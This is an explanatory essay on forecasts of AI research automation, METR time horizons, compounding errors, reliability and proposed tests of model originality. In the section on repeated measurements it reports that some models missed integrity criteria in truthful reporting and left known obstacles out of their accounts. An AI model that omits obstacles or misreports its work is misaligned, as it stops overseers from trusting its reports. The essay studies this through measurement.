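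The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To count, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
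|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 (a target) |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI completes research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations |
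| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 (median, if before 2100) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |

OpenAI's target is easier to meet than the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI's aim as a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", which a model could do while people still chose the research directions. The months-long projects that Chan and colleagues discuss could also start from a person's question. The AI Futures Project expects a harder milestone sooner, so its disagreement with OpenAI is larger than the difference in dates suggests.

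Definitions also explain little of the gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, since both describe an AI that beats top professionals at nearly all desk work. The panel's experts gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100, and their median date, assuming it does, is 2050. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The AI Futures Project gives about the same chance of it happening before 2028. The panel answered in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's study of Anthropic, and the institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress. But even if the panel moved its forecast a few years earlier, most of the gap would remain.

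The AI Futures Project has quickly changed its forecast dates. According to Mowshowitz, Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and METR's report was the biggest influence on the group. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration they now see. It is sensible for them to update, but most of the evidence for the acceleration is redacted, and the next report could change the dates again. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

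According to Linch, Ajeya Cotra estimated after METR's report that AI now makes the research work at Anthropic about ten times as fast. This fits METR's doubling of overall progress if labour is about a third of research effort, because the cube root of 10 is about 2.2.

Cubing also magnifies any error. Under the same assumption, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace implies research work about 2 to 27 times as fast. 80,000 Hours reports that Toby Ord puts the pace at 1.4 times the old one, because one of the models behind the trend came from an unusually large training run. That would imply research work less than three times as fast.

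Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) reports that Cotra has also said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. A naive extrapolation can give very different dates depending on the curve. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's automation ratings and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If the share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, as it did between February and August 2026, it reaches 100% around February 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it passes 90% by February 2027. Six months of data is not enough to determine which curve is right. In either case, people supervise the work at this level.

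### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Many of these forecasts rely on METR's time horizon. METR gives a model a large set of tasks and times skilled people on the same ones. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A standard form of this curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* measures how steeply success falls. The 50% horizon is *h*. The 80% horizon is shorter, at *h* divided by 4^(1/b).

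For Claude Mythos Preview, Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours, and Anthropic cites METR's finding of a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, *b* is 1, and the curve gives a 90% horizon of under two hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. If it is longer, the curve is flatter and the 99% horizon is shorter. METR did not measure a 99% horizon, so the ten-minute figure is only an extrapolation from the fitted curve. But it shows why a model that sometimes completes two-day tasks may still need someone to check its work on ten-minute tasks.

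Forecasters turn these numbers into dates by assuming a doubling time. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is nine doublings from four hours. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach one year around the start of 2029. Requiring three years would add only about six months, because tripling the requirement adds less than two doublings. Kokotajlo's median in that update was mid-2028, earlier than this steady trend gives.

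The same arithmetic converts Naam's objection into a delay. His 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI is about five doublings, or 20 months. The tenfold correction for experts' speed reduces the delay to about seven months. If the horizon for real work is also growing more slowly than the horizon on benchmarks, as Naam finds, the delay will lengthen over time.

### Why the old tasks ran out

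To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026, its suite had too few hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the usual rate. METR could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

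The tasks also differ from research in ways unrelated to their length. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists several that METR acknowledged: a program can score every task, the agent deals with no other agents, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. He also argues that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. A faulty sample would shift every model's horizon together, so this objection weakens the claim that a model can do a week's work more than it weakens the claim that newer models do better.

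METR changed the suite in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

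Two of the new tasks call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing useful evaluations is part of AI research, so failing at it is better evidence of the remaining gap than a low score on a puzzle would be. But this is a single result, so it does not show how quickly the gap is closing.

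Public scores can understate progress too. METR points out that improvement in models' mathematics scores has not sped up much, even as AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### When small errors add up

METR noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with single steps. In a simple model that shows why, a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *q*, and one failure ruins the task, so the chance of success is *qⁿ*.

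| Reliability of each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

In this model, an agent with a tenth of the error rate can take ten times as many steps at the same overall success rate. So if the horizon doubles every four months, the error rate would be halving every four months, which is a tenfold drop in about 13 months.

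The arithmetic no longer holds when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten before they do harm is in effect 99.9% reliable per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Repair works well when errors are easy to see. The agents in the shadow evaluations recovered from machine crashes because a crash is easy to notice and the agent can restart the machine.

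An agent fails to fix an error when it cannot see the error or when its check contains the same mistake as its work. Claude Fable 5 checked its count of experiments against the same script that had left some out, so the check could not reveal the omission. If a tenth of an agent's errors are of this kind, self-checking can catch at most 90% of them all. On a 1,000-step project with a 1% error rate per step, the agent's chance of success is then at most 37%, however many times it checks its work. A different checker might catch the remaining errors if it does not share the agent's blind spot.

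Errors of judgement fit the model badly, because a project may contain only a few important decisions. Suppose a project has 100 routine steps, each 99.9% reliable, and five decisions, each of which the agent gets right 70% of the time. All the routine steps succeed in about 90% of attempts, but all five decisions are right in only 17%, so the project succeeds about 15% of the time. Cutting the error rate on routine steps tenfold raises this to less than 17%. Getting each decision right 90% of the time, with the routine steps unchanged, would raise it to 53%. An agent could also repair a bad decision by going back to an earlier idea, but the agents in the shadow evaluations rarely did so, even when they had days left.

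### Limits that fell within months

Recent predictions that AI will be unable to do something have often been wrong. Holden Karnofsky (2025) wrote in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that many such claims had proved false by January 2025, and that it had become hard to create a benchmark that stayed difficult for AI. Several newer benchmarks have since stopped being difficult too.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version, and Epoch said that the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

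Scores rose faster on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. In March 2026 the best model scored about 0.5%. By September, Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what stays in the model's context. Much of the apparent limit therefore came from the software around the model, which engineers can change in weeks.

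Models have also become much better at reproducing published studies, which is part of a researcher's job. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun a study from its code and data and get the same results. Anthropic reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

Predictions of rapid progress have also failed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted artificial general intelligence for 2010 in a 1988 forecast, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999.

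### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, uses cars to warn that the last gains in reliability are hard. A car that drives well 90% of the time makes an impressive demonstration, but its driver still has to watch the road. Engineers must then add one nine at a time, reaching 99%, then 99.9% and beyond. As Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott describe this "march of nines", each further nine takes roughly as much work as all the earlier ones together.

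If the first nine of reliability takes one unit of work, and the next four take one, two, four and eight, then five nines take 16 units. If every nine took the same amount of work, five nines would take only five units. In both cases an agent can look almost finished long before it is, but in the first case each nine after the second takes longer than the one before.

Neither record is a good guide to research judgement. Benchmarks use questions with scorable answers, and developers can train on similar questions, so they were most likely to overcome the limits that benchmarks measured. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to research than FrontierMath is because the player has to work out the goal. But the game always has a goal, and software can check whether the player has reached it, while a new research question may have no useful answer.

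But driving demands more reliability than research in one respect, because a single mistake can kill someone. Agents don't need many nines of reliability to generate ideas if an easy check can filter out the bad ones, but they do need them to report results. If one in a hundred of an agent's claims is false and could waste a large training run, people still have to check its claims. The march of nines therefore supports the view that people will have to keep checking more strongly than the view that agents will lack ideas.

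### What repeated measurements show

Error detection has the best record of repeated measurement. On the Zurich team's single-error test, the share of errors that the best checker missed fell from about 70% to 17% in roughly a year, and then to 1% in five months. The second drop was proportionally larger and took less time, so progress so far does not look like a "march of nines", in which each tenfold cut in errors takes about as much work as the last. But other studies found lower detection rates, and nobody has published a comparable series for errors made by accident.

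The closest thing to a trend in truthful reporting comes from running older and newer models on the same 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 11% of the integrity criteria, and its successor Astra missed about 2%. Anthropic's Opus 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8, but Opus 5.5 did much better. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra left out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Honesty seems to depend on how a company trains each model as well as on how capable the model is, so it can improve quickly but also get worse. Researchers have run the hand audit of misattributed numbers and the test with impossible tasks only once each.

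The only trend data on judgement is a short series from Anthropic, in which the share of researchers' bad decisions that Claude improved on rose from 51% to 64% in five months. The test did not measure whether models could come up with new ideas. OpenAI's success rates on longer research tasks also rose during 2026, but better engineering alone can produce such a rise.

Independent experts have not repeatedly judged the originality of finished work by successive models. The nearest substitute is METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models worked on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from 2025, found only apparent gains that turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, from 2026, found real gains of about 1%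 and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project. He considered many of them unoriginal but praised one clever change by GPT-5.5.

This is good evidence that newer models find more useful improvements, but weak evidence about originality, because a model could get these gains by applying known techniques more carefully.

### Repeat tests for originality

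METR could rerun its evaluation-design task with every major model and count how many of the designs its staff later used. The baseline is zero, so even a few adopted designs would be informative. To keep standards from drifting, staff would grade designs from new models, old models and people together, without knowing who or what had made each one.

Epoch AI could turn InnovationEval into a series by choosing several newly published training methods each quarter and testing only models whose training ended before publication. It would do fresh runs of the models' methods to remove lucky results, then score them as before. It would also test older models on the same published methods, because some quarters' methods may be harder than others.

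The most direct test of whether models are becoming more original would be to repeat the study in which people carried out ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed them. The original took over 4,000 hours of researchers' time, so repeating it every year would be expensive for a university, but a laboratory that wants to know when models can take over proposing ideas could easily afford it. Originality would be improving if ideas from newer models kept their high novelty scores after the experiments, whereas if the scores still fell, the models would only have become better at writing proposals.

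These tests would have to be larger than most so far. Suppose an old model produces a result that experts value on 10% of questions. Researchers would need about 32 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 200 to detect a rise to 20%. A few dozen questions a year could therefore reveal a sudden, large improvement in research judgement but would probably miss a slow one, even if the success rate had doubled.
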